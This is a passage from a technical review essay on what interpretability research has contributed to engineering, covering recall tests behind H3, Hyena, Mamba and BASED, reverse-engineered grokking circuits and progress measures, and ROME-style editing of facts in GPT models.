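zⁿ⁺¹_t = xⁿ_t · (hⁿ ∗ zⁿ)_t

Here v and the various x are computed from the input much as values and queries are, the hⁿ are learned convolution filters, and ∗ denotes convolution. The formula covers GSS with one such step and H3 with two, so Hyena generalises both. Poli and colleagues reported that a 335-million-parameter version without attention layers matched a transformer's perplexity on the Pile with 20% less computation. On recall tasks with very long sequences, Hyena beat other alternatives to attention by more than 50 percentage points.

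By the end of 2023 there was reason to doubt that convolution-based language models had caught up with transformers. In *Zoology*, Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023) trained 17 language models of five types on the same data and found that the best convolution-based models were still up to 2.1 points of perplexity behind. They then sorted the models' predictions into groups to locate the gap. One group contained predictions that completed a pair of tokens seen earlier in the same text but too rare in the training data for the model to have memorised. If a text mentions Tim Rice twice, for example, predicting "Rice" after the second "Tim" belongs to this group.

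The group made up only 6.4% of tokens but accounted for 82% of the gap on average. In one comparison, a transformer with 70 million parameters had a perplexity of 2.41 on these tokens, while a Hyena model with 1.4 billion had 3.43. H3 also did worse than the transformer on repeated pairs, with a perplexity of 6.75 against 2.16 at the smallest size for which Arora and colleagues report H3 results, though the two were almost equal on all other tokens.

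H3 and Hyena passed the recall tests because the tests were too easy. Each sequence contained one question, always in the same place, and the vocabulary had fewer tokens than the model's vectors had dimensions. The written-out solution for H3 gives each key a separate head, so four keys need four heads, and a language model's vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens would need far too many.

Arora and colleagues therefore devised a harder version, multi-query associative recall. After reading "A 4 B 3 C 6 F 1 E 2", the model has to recall the number that followed each of A, C, F, E and B, in that order. The vocabulary has 8,192 tokens. Transformers solved the task with vectors of length 64 at every sequence length tested, up to 512 tokens. The convolution-based models generally reached 90% accuracy only when their vectors were at least as long as the sequence. A convolution filter gives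 a fixed weight to each distance, so the model needs extra capacity for every distance at which a match might occur.

Based on this diagnosis, the researchers added three attention layers to a simple convolution-based model with about 360 million parameters. These layers acted only at tokens that had appeared earlier in the text. Perplexity fell from 11.01 to 9.54, close to the transformer's 9.44. When the attention acted at randomly chosen tokens instead, perplexity was 12.94. An induction head also has something to copy only when the current token has occurred before, so the result supports the view that much of attention's advantage on text comes from this kind of lookup. However, the selective version was a prototype, and ordinary attention in the same three layers reached a lower perplexity of 8.59.

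### Mamba and BASED

*Zoology* suggested that a model should decide what to do with each token from the text itself, not from fixed weights. In *Mamba* (2023), released the same month, Albert Gu and Tri Dao, one of H3's lead developers, proposed state-space models that can do this, to fix earlier models' poor performance on text. *From Markov to Laplace* (2025) describes how the later version, Mamba-2, multiplies the old state by a factor a_t between 0 and 1 before adding new information. Because a_t depends on the input, the model can keep its state almost intact after one token and nearly erase it after another.

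BASED, Potts's other example, is only loosely a state-space model. As Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Simple linear attention language models balance the recall-throughput tradeoff*, it combines two simplified forms of attention. One is linear attention, which replaces the usual exponential comparison of a query and a key with the product of two transformed vectors, φ(q) · φ(k). This allows the model to add each key and value to a running total of fixed size instead of keeping them separately. For BASED they chose φ so that

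φ(q) · φ(k) = 1 + q · k + (q · k)² / 2

which is the start of the series for the exponential. The other component is ordinary attention over only the last 64 tokens or fewer. Linear attention can reach far back but is imprecise, and the short window handles the exact shifts and comparisons between neighbouring tokens that recall needs.

The multi-query test guided several of these choices. Arora and colleagues used it to compare versions of φ and to plot recall against state size for six types of model. In almost every case, a larger state gave better recall. They also proved that a model with a running state can solve the task exactly only if the state grows at least in proportion to the length of the sequence. Intuitively, the model must store every pair because any of them could be queried later. A good design can use a given amount of memory better, but no insight from induction heads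 or elsewhere can remove this limit.

Their comparison at about 360 million parameters includes H3. Besides measuring perplexity, they tested whether the models could extract facts from web pages and unstructured documents, and answer questions about a passage.

| Model | Perplexity, all text | Perplexity, repeated pairs | Web pages | Documents | Questions on a passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
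| Transformer | 8.39 | 1.87 | 37.6 | 58.0 | 27.2 |
| BASED | 8.65 | 2.07 | 22.8 | 11.7 | 25.1 |
| Mamba | 8.64 | 2.21 | 25.6 | 6.5 | 24.1 |
| H3 | 10.60 | 4.88 | 17.6 | 0.6 | 7.9 |

H3, which had looked nearly as good as a transformer a little over a year earlier, extracted almost nothing from the documents. BASED and Mamba did much better, but the transformer's lead was still far larger than one would expect from their perplexities. With 1.3 billion parameters, BASED beat Mamba on all three tasks, by 6.2 points on average. On the documents, BASED scored 24.4%, Mamba 12.9% and the transformer 73.2%. BASED generated text about 24 times as fast as the transformer in the main comparison, but some of that speedup came from code the team wrote for particular graphics chips.

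These results make BASED a better model than H3, and arguably than Mamba, for work that depends on recall. They also show that the engineers who benefit are those who need speed and low memory use more than accuracy on long documents.

### What the study of induction heads added

The designers credit interpretability research. Fu and colleagues write that research into how transformers work informed both the design of H3 and the choice of tests. They also use the induction-head account to sketch how two attention layers would solve associative recall, and note that the first layer's attention approximates the shift matrix used in H3. Poli and colleagues cite the study of induction heads as evidence that attention uses only a small part of its capacity on language. According to *Zoology*, researchers adopted associative recall as a design tool because earlier work from Anthropic had argued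 that it predicts how well a model learns in context.

The acknowledgement is plausible because H3 appeared in the same year as the main study of induction heads and the layer closely resembles the circuit, though researchers sometimes cite a famous result to justify a choice they would have made anyway. The evidence also comes from a small group. Christopher Ré of Stanford co-wrote *Zoology* and the papers on H3, Hyena and BASED, and Dao co-wrote those on H3, Hyena and Mamba. Their papers are therefore good evidence of what influenced one group, but they provide little evidence of what the field would have done without that influence.

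The tests came less from research on the circuit than their names suggest. In *Zoology*, Arora and colleagues trace work on associative recall to 1969 and to the networks that John Hopfield proposed in 1982. They report that neural Turing machines (2014) and fast weights (2016), two ways of giving a recurrent network a better memory, were tested on tasks very similar to the one H3 passed. Fu and colleagues cite the 2016 paper for associative recall. Anyone trying to improve a model with a fixed-size memory had an obvious reason to look at how earlier researchers had tested such memories.

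The older test, associative recall, is also closer in one respect to what induction heads do. It requires matching any token, as an induction head can, whereas the cue in the induction-head test is always the same special marker. S4D did worse on the induction-head test, scoring 35.6% compared with 86.0% on associative recall, but 86.0% was far enough below attention's perfect score to suggest the same problem.

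H3's other components also existed already. Fu and colleagues took the multiplications from linear attention and compared them to the gates in LSTMs, recurrent networks from the 1990s. RWKV, a model from a different group that also relies on gating, had lower perplexity than H3 at the two sizes where *Zoology* reports results for both. H3's design was therefore not the only way to build a good model without full attention.

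The most plausible way to have found the recall problem without knowing about the circuit is to sort a model's mistakes. This requires only the model's predictions and the text. Someone reading through a state-space model's worst mistakes would have noticed that many were names that had appeared a few lines earlier. This looks easier in hindsight than it was, because Arora and colleagues already had reason to suspect recall when they sorted the predictions. A researcher without that suspicion might have started with grammar or rare words. But error analysis is standard practice, and it found a weakness that tests inspired by the circuit had missed for a year.

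The induction-head research probably gave designers in 2022 a reason to take an old test seriously and a worked example of a mechanism that could pass it. It may have made H3 arrive sooner, but someone might well have built such a layer without it. The research contributed to engineering, though less than Potts's phrase "led to" implies.

Part of the original reason for the tests has also weakened. Fu and colleagues relied on the claim that the abilities behind these tasks account for most in-context learning, but Yin and Steinhardt later cast doubt on that claim for few-shot learning in larger models. Better recall can still be useful because it improves the prediction of repeated text, which is the best-supported part of the induction-head account. These architectures provide little evidence about learning from examples. With five examples in the prompt instead of none, BASED's SuperGLUE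 average rose from 45.7% to 48.0% and Mamba's fell from 46.6% to 45.2%. Arora and colleagues suggest that Mamba's limited recall could be responsible, but the changes are small and the two models differ in many other ways.

The multi-query test may prove more useful than H3 or BASED. Arora and colleagues published the code so that others could run the test on new architectures, and a designer can use it to reject a poor layer before paying to train a large model. Artificial tasks were still in use in 2025, when *From Markov to Laplace* examined how Mamba learns in context from Markov chains, random sequences in which the next symbol depends only on the few before it. That paper studied an existing architecture and did not test associative recall, so it is at most indirect evidence about how developers chose the mixture of attention and layers that need less computation in the hybrid models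 of 2025 and 2026.

### Capability and safety

Someone who supports interpretability because it might make AI safer has reason not to count any of this as a success. H3, Hyena, Mamba and BASED make language models cheaper to train or run, but none of them makes a model easier to check or control. On this view, such payoffs are at best irrelevant to the purpose of the research and at worst, as Nanda feared, harmful.

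Potts does not share the worry. He advises the field to make more concrete improvements to models and to "diversify away from AI safety". He sees better architectures as the kind of result interpretability should produce.

The objection is sound, but it doesn't address Casper's complaint, which was about engineering. A layer that cuts perplexity by 3 points is a partial answer to that complaint, whether or not it improves safety. It is only partial because two ordinary attention layers had very nearly the same effect. The result doesn't address Segerie's concern, which was about safety.

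The size of the harm also depends on how much the research contributed. If designers would soon have reached similar models through old recall tests and error analysis, the research on induction heads did little to improve architectures or add capability. A critic who dismisses the engineering payoff as inevitable cannot also treat it as a serious setback for safety.

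## Reverse-engineering grokking and the progress measures it gave

Some networks memorise their training examples quickly and learn the underlying rule only much later, when their accuracy on new examples suddenly jumps. Researchers call this grokking. In January 2023 a team led by Neel Nanda published the complete algorithm of a small network that had grokked addition, and used it to define two measures that improve steadily before the jump. Similar measures for large models might give developers some warning of new abilities, including dangerous ones. But calculating Nanda's measures requires knowing the algorithm the network ends up with. Researchers have also found several ways to shorten or prevent the delay between memorising the examples and learning the rule, without decoding a network.

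### Learning long after memorising

OpenAI researchers first reported grokking in small transformers trained to fill gaps in arithmetic tables. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) represented every number as an arbitrary symbol, so the inputs did not show that 5 comes after 4. In their best-known example, the network trained on half of the table for division modulo 97. It got nearly all of that half right within 1,000 steps. On the other half, it made very little progress until about step 100,000 and needed close to a million steps to get nearly all of it right.

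For this run they had left out weight decay, a standard penalty that keeps a network's weights small, to show how long the delay could be. In other experiments, weight decay more than halved the amount of data that networks needed, compared with most other adjustments to training. When the network trained on a large share of the table, its accuracy on the two parts rose more or less together, but with little data the delay grew quickly. When the task was to combine permutations (reorderings) of five items, networks that trained on 25 to 30% of the table took 40 to 50% longer to generalise for each further 1% of the data the team removed.

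More data and weight decay were already known as simple ways to avoid a long delay before a network generalizes, a year before Nanda's team published its circuit. Neither remedy explains why a network that already gets its training examples right goes on to learn anything else.

### Addition as rotation

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons to add two numbers modulo 113. They trained it with weight decay on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The model memorised these pairs early on and began to answer the others correctly after around 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training data.

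One of the team, Tom Lieberum, noticed that activations inside such a network rise and fall periodically as the input numbers increase. Nanda worked out from the weights that the network places the numbers on circles and adds them by adding angles. Let w = 2πk/113, where the whole number k is called a frequency. The network calculates the answer in three steps:

1. The embedding matrix, which turns each input token into a vector, supplies cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb). These give the positions of a and b on a circle.
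2. The attention and MLP layers combine them using the identities that schoolchildren learn for sums of angles, such as cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb).
3. The output matrices compare the result with every candidate answer c by calculating cos(w(a+b−c)), which is largest when c is correct.

The network does this for several frequencies and adds up the results:

score(c) = Σ_k cos(2πk(a+b−c)/113)

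In the team's main network, the frequencies were 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If a = 50 and b = 80, their sum is 130, so the right answer modulo 113 is 17. The table gives the scores for 17 and three wrong answers, with each frequency weighted equally.

| Candidate c | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 18 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
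| 25 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |
| 33 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.59 |

Only the right answer, 17, gets the full score at every frequency. A single frequency would not be enough to pick it out reliably. For example, the wave for k = 14 repeats about every eight numbers, so it gives 17 and 25 nearly the same score. With all five frequencies, the highest-scoring wrong answers are 33 and 1, both 16 away from 17, with 2.59 each. The real network weights its frequencies somewhat unequally, so these totals illustrate the method but do not reproduce the network's outputs.

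The evidence that the network works this way is unusually strong. Its embedding matrix made significant use of only six of the 56 possible frequencies, and the later layers used five of those. A weighted sum of the five cosines explained 95% of the variance in the network's logits. The team then tested the account by ablation:

- Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss significantly.
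- Removing everything except the five frequencies lowered the loss by 70%.
- Replacing the activations of 433 neurons with simple formulas in sines and cosines raised the loss by only 3%.
- Blocking the ten directions that carry the five sines and five cosines from the neurons to the logits raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 that a network would get by treating all 113 answers as equally likely.

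The result of the second test is especially convincing. If the explanation had left out something the network needed, deleting everything outside it should have made performance worse. Performance improved, so the deleted parts seem to have been mostly noise.

The account fits some networks less well. In three networks the team trained with a modest amount of dropout, which turns off random units during training, the cosines explained only 71 to 74% of the variance in the logits, although the networks were right about 99.6% of the time. The frequencies also vary between networks. A network trained to add modulo 109 used 29, 37, 38 and 49.

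### Restricted loss and excluded loss

Because the finished network relies on five known frequencies, the researchers could return to copies saved during training and look for early signs of the circuit. They used a Fourier transform to write each copy's logits as a sum of waves in a and b, and defined two measures:

- Restricted loss is the loss when only the waves that track a+b at the five key frequencies remain, along with a constant. It indicates how well the network would add if it used nothing but the circuit.
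- Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs after removal of the key frequencies. Memorised answers should be spread over many frequencies and survive this, but answers that come from the circuit should not.

The two measures divided training into three phases.

| Phase | Epochs | Training loss | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | falls | high | high | falls |
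| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | low | high | starts to fall | rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | low | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

In the middle phase, the network's answers show no visible change for 8,000 epochs, but the rise in excluded loss shows that the network increasingly relies on the circuit, even for pairs it had memorised. Test loss stays high because the memorising weights are still there, and they presumably give wrong answers for pairs they never stored. The circuit does the same job with smaller weights, so weight decay gradually removes the memorised answers, and test loss then drops suddenly.

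The researchers also tracked the sum of the squared weights, a much cruder quantity that anyone can plot without knowing what the network has learned. It fell smoothly during circuit formation and more sharply during cleanup, and its curve bent at each change of phase. It would have shown that the network was still changing while the losses were flat, but not that the change was an improvement, because only restricted loss indicates how good the hidden circuit has become.

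### A different algorithm for the same sum

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, called Nanda's algorithm the Clock and found that a slight change to the network can produce a different one. They trained two one-layer transformers to add modulo 59, one with ordinary attention and one whose attention was constant. The ordinary one used the Clock. The other also placed numbers on circles, but used an algorithm they named the Pizza. For one frequency, the scores are

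Clock: score(c) = cos(w(a+b−c))

Pizza: score(c) = |cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c))

The Clock has to multiply numbers that depend on a by numbers that depend on b, which attention makes possible. The Pizza instead takes the midpoint between the points for a and b on the circle. The midpoint's direction from the centre indicates the sum, but its distance from the centre depends on a−b. If a and b lie almost opposite each other, the midpoint is so close to the centre that its direction is hard to read. The network makes up for this by using several circles. Its accuracy was 32.8% with only one circle left in place and 91.4% with three.

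When the researchers isolated each of the three main circles, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the logits and the Clock formula about 75%. A wrong account of a network can therefore seem quite accurate if no one has thought of a better one.

These results are consistent with Nanda's analysis, since the network with ordinary attention did use the Clock. But they show a limit of restricted loss, which keeps only waves that depend on a+b. Averaging the Pizza formula over all values of a−b leaves the Clock formula multiplied by about 0.64, so restricted loss would track a Pizza network's progress but leave out the dependence on a−b that distinguishes it from a Clock network.

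How much this matters depends on the level of description. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both kinds of network carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. Each group of neurons narrows the answer to a set of roughly evenly spaced candidates, such as 9, 17 and 25 for frequency 14, and together the groups single out one. This may be a good general explanation of how networks add, but an engineer trying to predict which sums a network is likely to get wrong would need to distinguish the Clock from the Pizza.

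### A disputed circuit

The dispute over permutations is more worrying, because two teams studied the same kind of network and decoded it differently. Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Nanda had tried to extend the account of addition to networks that combine two permutations a and b into one. According to them, the network turns each permutation into a matrix, multiplies the matrices and scores each candidate by

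score(c) = trace(ρ(a) · ρ(b) · ρ(c⁻¹))

where ρ(a) is the matrix for a, c⁻¹ is the permutation that undoes c, and the trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. If the matrices represent rotations of a circle, this is just twice the cosine in the formula for addition, so it was a natural generalisation.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the experiment with permutations of five and six items and found no sign of matrix multiplication, apart from a trivial case that tracks whether a permutation is odd or even. They found instead that neurons sort permutations into sets called cosets, such as all those that put item 5 in the first position. A typical neuron receives one number from each of the two input permutations. These numbers add up to zero when the combined permutation belongs to the neuron's coset, and usually don't otherwise.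 For five items, 25 such tests are enough to identify any permutation.

Over 99% of the neurons in 228 trained networks fitted this pattern to some degree, most of them almost perfectly. Stander and colleagues then intervened in the networks for five items. If cancellation matters, reversing the sign of both inputs to every neuron should leave accuracy intact, but reversing only one should destroy it. Accuracy was 100% after the first change and 0% after the second. They also replaced the function that each neuron applies to its input with the absolute value. The original function outputs zero for every negative number, so its output does not distinguish a negative result from a cancellation. The absolute value does, and using it reduced the average loss from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³.

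The matrix account gives no reason to expect that last result, and Stander and colleagues argue that most of the evidence for the matrix account fits the coset account equally well. They were judging a rival to their own explanation, but their interventions make the coset account much more convincing than the matrix one. Power and colleagues had seen a hint of the coset structure in 2022. In their simple plot of the output weights of a network trained on permutations of five items, the permutations formed clusters, and each cluster was a coset.

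Replacing the neurons' function was also a small payoff of the kind Casper wanted, because the researchers used their explanation to improve a finished network with a single change. The improvement had no practical use, since the networks were already right 99.99% of the time.

Both teams could run these tiny networks on every possible input and draw on a well-developed branch of mathematics. Researchers have neither advantage with a large language model. A progress measure based on a mistaken account of such a model might rise smoothly while tracking the wrong thing.

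### Why the measures do not give a warning

Nanda and colleagues acknowledged that their progress measures could not give advance warning of the jump, because there was no general way to tell from them when it would come. They also noted that the analysis took a lot of manual work and that the measures apply only to small networks on one task.

The main obstacle is that calculating restricted and excluded loss requires the key frequencies, which the researchers read from the finished network. A new network may use different ones. The calculation also uses the network's output for every possible pair of numbers. There are only 12,769 pairs, but nobody could run a language model on every possible prompt.

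Another of the team's measures, the Gini coefficient, avoids the first problem. Economists use it to measure income inequality, but it can also indicate whether a few frequencies dominate a network's weights. Using it requires guessing that the solution is periodic, but not knowing which frequencies the solution uses. However, it rose sharply only during cleanup, when the test loss was already dropping.

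The project does not seem to have started as a way to warn of new abilities. Nanda told AXRP that he had tried hard to understand the network at the end of training, and that the story of what happened during training "just fell out". The contribution notes credit Jacob Steinhardt with suggesting that the results be presented as progress measures. According to *Beyond Progress Measures* (2025), the term came from a 2022 study by Boaz Barak and colleagues. That study concerned sparse parity, a task in which a network has to learn whether an odd number of certain hidden inputs are switched on. Barak's team proved that training would gradually strengthen a particular mechanism and derived a measure from the theory, without reverse-engineering a trained network.

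Nanda and colleagues described three ways the approach might eventually work for large models. Researchers might learn to decode large models directly. They might decode a mechanism in a small model and then look for it in a large one, as with induction heads, though in that case the mechanism and the ability appeared at about the same time. Or they might find measures that work for any task, perhaps by testing candidates on small networks they already understand. Such general measures would be the most useful to developers, who would not need to know in advance what a model was going to learn.

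According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, researchers usually work as Nanda's team did: they analyse the mechanism at the end of training, derive a measure from it and apply that measure to earlier checkpoints. The review names grokking as the setting where they have demonstrated this most completely. None of the researchers discussed here has used such a measure to forecast an ability in a model whose algorithm was still unknown.

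### Controlling the delay through the size of the weights

*Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) explained grokking in terms of the weight norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights), without decoding any circuit. Networks with a wide range of large norms can fit the training data, but those that also do well on new data have norms close to a particular value, w_c. A network whose norm starts or grows too large soon fits the training data but doesn't generalise. Weight decay then slowly shrinks its weights until the norm is close to w_c and the network generalises.

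The theory gives an estimate of the delay. If weight decay of strength γ is the only thing still changing the norm, the norm shrinks exponentially from its starting value w_0, and the network reaches w_c after

t ≈ ln(w_0 / w_c) / γ

Halving the weight decay should therefore double the wait before grokking. Liu and colleagues tested this in Nanda's set-up, with the same architecture and the same sums modulo 113, and the relationship held over roughly two orders of magnitude. After watching one such network grok, someone can use this rule to predict roughly how long another will take with a different weight decay, which restricted loss could not predict. The rule does not work for a new task because its constant has to come from an earlier run.

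They also nearly eliminated the delay by starting the network with 80% of the usual weight norm and rescaling the weights after every step to keep the norm constant. Training and test accuracy then rose together. This fix requires no knowledge of frequencies, rotations or even the task, and it worked on the network whose circuit Nanda had decoded. Conversely, they produced grokking in networks that classified handwritten digits, judged film reviews or predicted properties of molecules, mainly by using few training examples and large starting weights.

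*The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) refines this picture, reporting that networks with the same architecture, optimiser, task size and weight decay grok at almost exactly the same weight norm. With strong weight decay, the norm at grokking was 48.9, 48.7 and 49.1 for three learning rates spanning a factor of ten, though the time to reach it varied sevenfold. A developer who knew this critical norm from earlier runs could watch a new run approach it. But the norm rises with task size and changes with the strength of weight decay, so the developer would have to measure it again for each new set-up.

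The norm may also be less fundamental than these results suggest. Prieto and colleagues, in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025), traced the failure to grok without weight decay to rounding errors. A network normally turns its logits into probabilities with the softmax function, which divides the exponential of each logit by the sum of all the exponentials. As the network becomes very confident, the wrong answers' exponentials become too small for the computer to register next to the right answer's. The loss then rounds to zero and training stops. They called this softmax collapse. Calculating with more precision prevents it, and so does their replacement for softmax:

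StableMax(x_i) = s(x_i) / Σ_j s(x_j)

where s is a function chosen to avoid the rounding problem. With StableMax, networks grokked on the common test tasks without any weight decay, and their norms did not show the usual rapid fall. Nanda and colleagues had found that their own networks never grokked without weight decay or some other form of regularisation. They had also noticed that lowering the precision of the loss calculation could destabilise training, but treated this as a side issue. Their circuit accurately describes what the network learned and still gave them no reason to suspect that ordinary rounding was one of the things holding it back.

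Grokking can occur in models that have no circuits to decode. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found it in linear regression and in Gaussian processes, a statistical method for fitting smooth curves. They also induced it on arithmetic data by adding irrelevant inputs. A general explanation of the delay therefore cannot depend on anything specific to transformers.

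### Predictions from competing circuits

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, took more from interpretability. They assumed that a network contains two competing circuits, one that memorises and one that generalises. With weight decay, training minimises

L = prediction loss + (α/2) · ‖θ‖²

where ‖θ‖ is the weight norm and α is the strength of the weight decay. A circuit is efficient if it can produce large logits, and so confident answers, from small weights. Training eventually favours the more efficient circuit. Grokking happens when the generalising circuit is more efficient but slower to learn.

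A memorising circuit needs more weight for each extra example it stores, while a circuit that adds correctly needs no more for a thousand pairs than for a hundred. There should therefore be a critical amount of training data at which the two are equally efficient. Varma and colleagues made several predictions from this and confirmed them in experiments:

- A network that has grokked should lose its ability if training continues on a set smaller than the critical size, even if the set contains nothing new. They called this ungrokking.
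- A network trained on about the critical amount may generalise late and only partly. They called this semi-grokking, and in one example test accuracy levelled off at 83%.
- The critical size should not depend on how strong the weight decay is.

Unlike restricted loss, the theory predicted behaviour that nobody had reported, as far as Varma and colleagues knew. They derived the predictions by asking how the parameter norm each circuit needs grows with the amount of training data, and did not use the sines and cosines.

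Interpretability research still deserves some credit. Varma and colleagues say their explanation belongs to a type that Nanda's team had proposed in an appendix. The team argued there that memorising becomes more complex with every example, while a general solution does not. That argument does not use the details of the circuit either, and the team called its evidence only suggestive. *Omnigrok* traces a related idea to a 2021 newsletter by Rohin Shah, who later co-wrote the study with Varma. But Nanda's ablations provided direct evidence that a general solution can form inside a network alongside the memorised one, which the theory assumes. Making this assumption credible may have been the decoded circuit's most useful contribution.

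### Faster grokking

Lee, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Grokfast*, tried to shorten the delay before generalisation. They attributed overfitting to the part of each weight's gradient that changes quickly from step to step and generalisation to the part that changes slowly, so they amplified the slow part. This takes only a few lines of code. They reported that it made networks grok more than 50 times as fast, and that it also worked on tasks with images, language and graphs.

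*NeuralGrok* (2025) describes a way to learn the gradient adjustment instead of setting it by hand. A small second network modifies the gradients that the main network computes from one part of the training data, then learns from whether the resulting update improved the main network's performance on another part. Like Grokfast, this method doesn't require knowing which algorithm the main network will learn.

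Someone with a slow training run can use these methods, which makes them payoffs in a way that restricted loss is not. It is less clear how many people have such a run. A 50-fold speed-up is impressive only if there would otherwise be a long delay, and experimenters usually had to create the delay. Liu and colleagues made a handwritten-digit classifier grok by cutting its training set from 60,000 images to 1,000 and enlarging its initial weights. It learned normally with standard settings. Nanda's team likewise saw grokking in five-digit addition when a network trained on 700 examples, but not when it received new examples at every step.

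In 2022, Liu and colleagues had not seen clear signs of grokking in large language models. They suggested that language might have no single tidy solution to discover, or that pre-training leaves a model with less to learn from scratch. If large language models don't grok, a fix for grokking would matter little for the models that developers most want to monitor. Circuits might still form unseen in those models, and a working progress measure would have to detect them forming.

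### Proof that a network can be understood

Nanda and colleagues presented their work as a proof of concept, and it is fairer to judge it as one than as a failed warning system. They showed that the network's weights contained a comprehensible algorithm, which critics could doubt before anyone had decoded a network completely. Nobody had programmed this algorithm, and few people would have guessed it. Behavioural testing could not have revealed it, because once the network had grokked, it gave the right answer to essentially every sum, as a Pizza network or a lookup table might.

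Even Casper thought the study was thorough enough to leave little doubt about how the network worked. But he also listed it among papers that showed fairly little engineering value, and wished such papers had gone further, for example by debugging networks or planting backdoors in them.

Casper listed three kinds of result that would persuade him, and the study comes closest to the one where a simpler program replaces a network. Nanda's team replaced much of the network with a few cosines, and its performance improved. However, Casper had asked for this on a non-trivial task, and addition modulo 113 takes only one line of code.

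## Editing facts and steering behaviour through model internals

In 2022, researchers traced individual facts to particular layers of a language model and developed a method for rewriting one fact at a time. The method clearly beat fine-tuning on their own test. A year later, another team found that knowing where a fact had been traced was almost useless for choosing which layer to edit. In 2023, several groups also learned to steer models by adding a vector to their activations. Steering works too, but simply prompting the model for the desired behaviour worked better in the largest comparison of the two. Both editing and steering need access to a model's internals, but it is much less clear that either needs an explanation of how the model works.

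### Tracing a fact to a layer

A language model that completes "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle" must have the fact somewhere in its weights. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for it with a method they called causal tracing, which runs the model three times on the same sentence:

1. In the clean run, the researchers record every activation.
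2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for the subject's tokens, here "The Space Needle". The model can no longer tell what the sentence is about, and the probability of "Seattle" collapses.
3. In the restored run, they add the noise again but overwrite one activation with its value from the clean run. If the probability of "Seattle" recovers, that activation carried information the model needed.

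The size of the recovery is the activation's indirect effect:

indirect effect = P(answer | noise, one activation restored) − P(answer | noise)

Meng and colleagues averaged the results of this test over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single activation at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points, nearly half of the loss. Activations at the very end of the sentence also mattered, as expected so close to the prediction, but the importance of the earlier site was a new finding. At that site, restoring only MLP layers recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring only attention recovered up to 1.6.

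"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" (2022) concluded that MLP layers in the middle of the model recall facts about a subject as the model finishes reading the subject's name, and that attention later copies those facts to the end of the sentence. The paper also conjectured that any of these layers could store any fact equally well.

### Rewriting one fact

To test the account, the team built an editor called ROME, short for rank-one model editing. ROME treats a weight matrix W inside one MLP layer as a memory. The matrix receives a key vector that represents the subject and returns a value vector that represents what the model knows about it. Moving the Space Needle to Paris takes three steps:

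1. ROME computes the key k by recording the activation inside the MLP at the last token of "Space Needle" and averaging it over 50 short random openings.
2. It searches for a value v that would make the model predict "Paris" if the layer produced it. A penalty discourages values that change how the model completes "Space Needle is a", so that the tower remains a tower.
3. It changes the matrix so that k now retrieves v:

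W_new = W + (v − W · k) · (C⁻¹ · k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹ · k)ᵀ · k)

Multiplying W_new by k gives exactly v because the other terms cancel. The matrix C records how keys vary across a sample of Wikipedia text, and including it minimises the disturbance to other memories. The change is "rank-one" because it is the product of two vectors.

Meng and colleagues compiled CounterFact, a demanding test made up of 21,919 false statements for a model to adopt. An edit succeeds if the new answer becomes more probable than the old one. It should also work on reworded prompts and leave answers about similar subjects unchanged. For example, an edit that places the Space Needle in another city should not change where the model places other buildings in Seattle. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three success rates.

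| Editor | Edited prompt, GPT-2 XL | Reworded prompt, GPT-2 XL | Similar subjects, GPT-2 XL | Overall, GPT-2 XL | Overall, GPT-J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 | 30.5 | 23.6 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 | 65.1 | 25.5 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 | 66.9 | 68.7 |
| MEND | 99.1 | 65.4 | 37.9 | 57.9 | 63.2 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 | 89.2 | 91.5 |

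Ordinary fine-tuning inserted the new fact but also applied it to similar subjects. Constrained fine-tuning, which limits how far any weight can move, protected those subjects, but its edits failed about half the time on reworded prompts. MEND, a second network trained to predict good weight changes, had both problems to some degree. ROME was the only method whose edits carried over to reworded prompts without affecting similar subjects. Its advantage was much smaller on an older question-answering test, where fine-tuning also produced the new answer more than 99% of the time.

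Fifteen volunteers compared text from models that ROME and constrained fine-tuning had edited with 50 facts. They were 1.8 times as likely to rate ROME's text as more consistent with the new fact, but they found it somewhat less fluent. Meng and colleagues made only modest claims about ROME's practical use and described it as a tool for understanding how models store knowledge. It changes one fact at a time. It also works in one direction only, so a model that has learned where the Space Needle is may still give the old answer when asked for Seattle's famous landmark. Their successor to ROME, MEMIT, makes many edits at once across several layers.

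### Whether the trace shows where to edit

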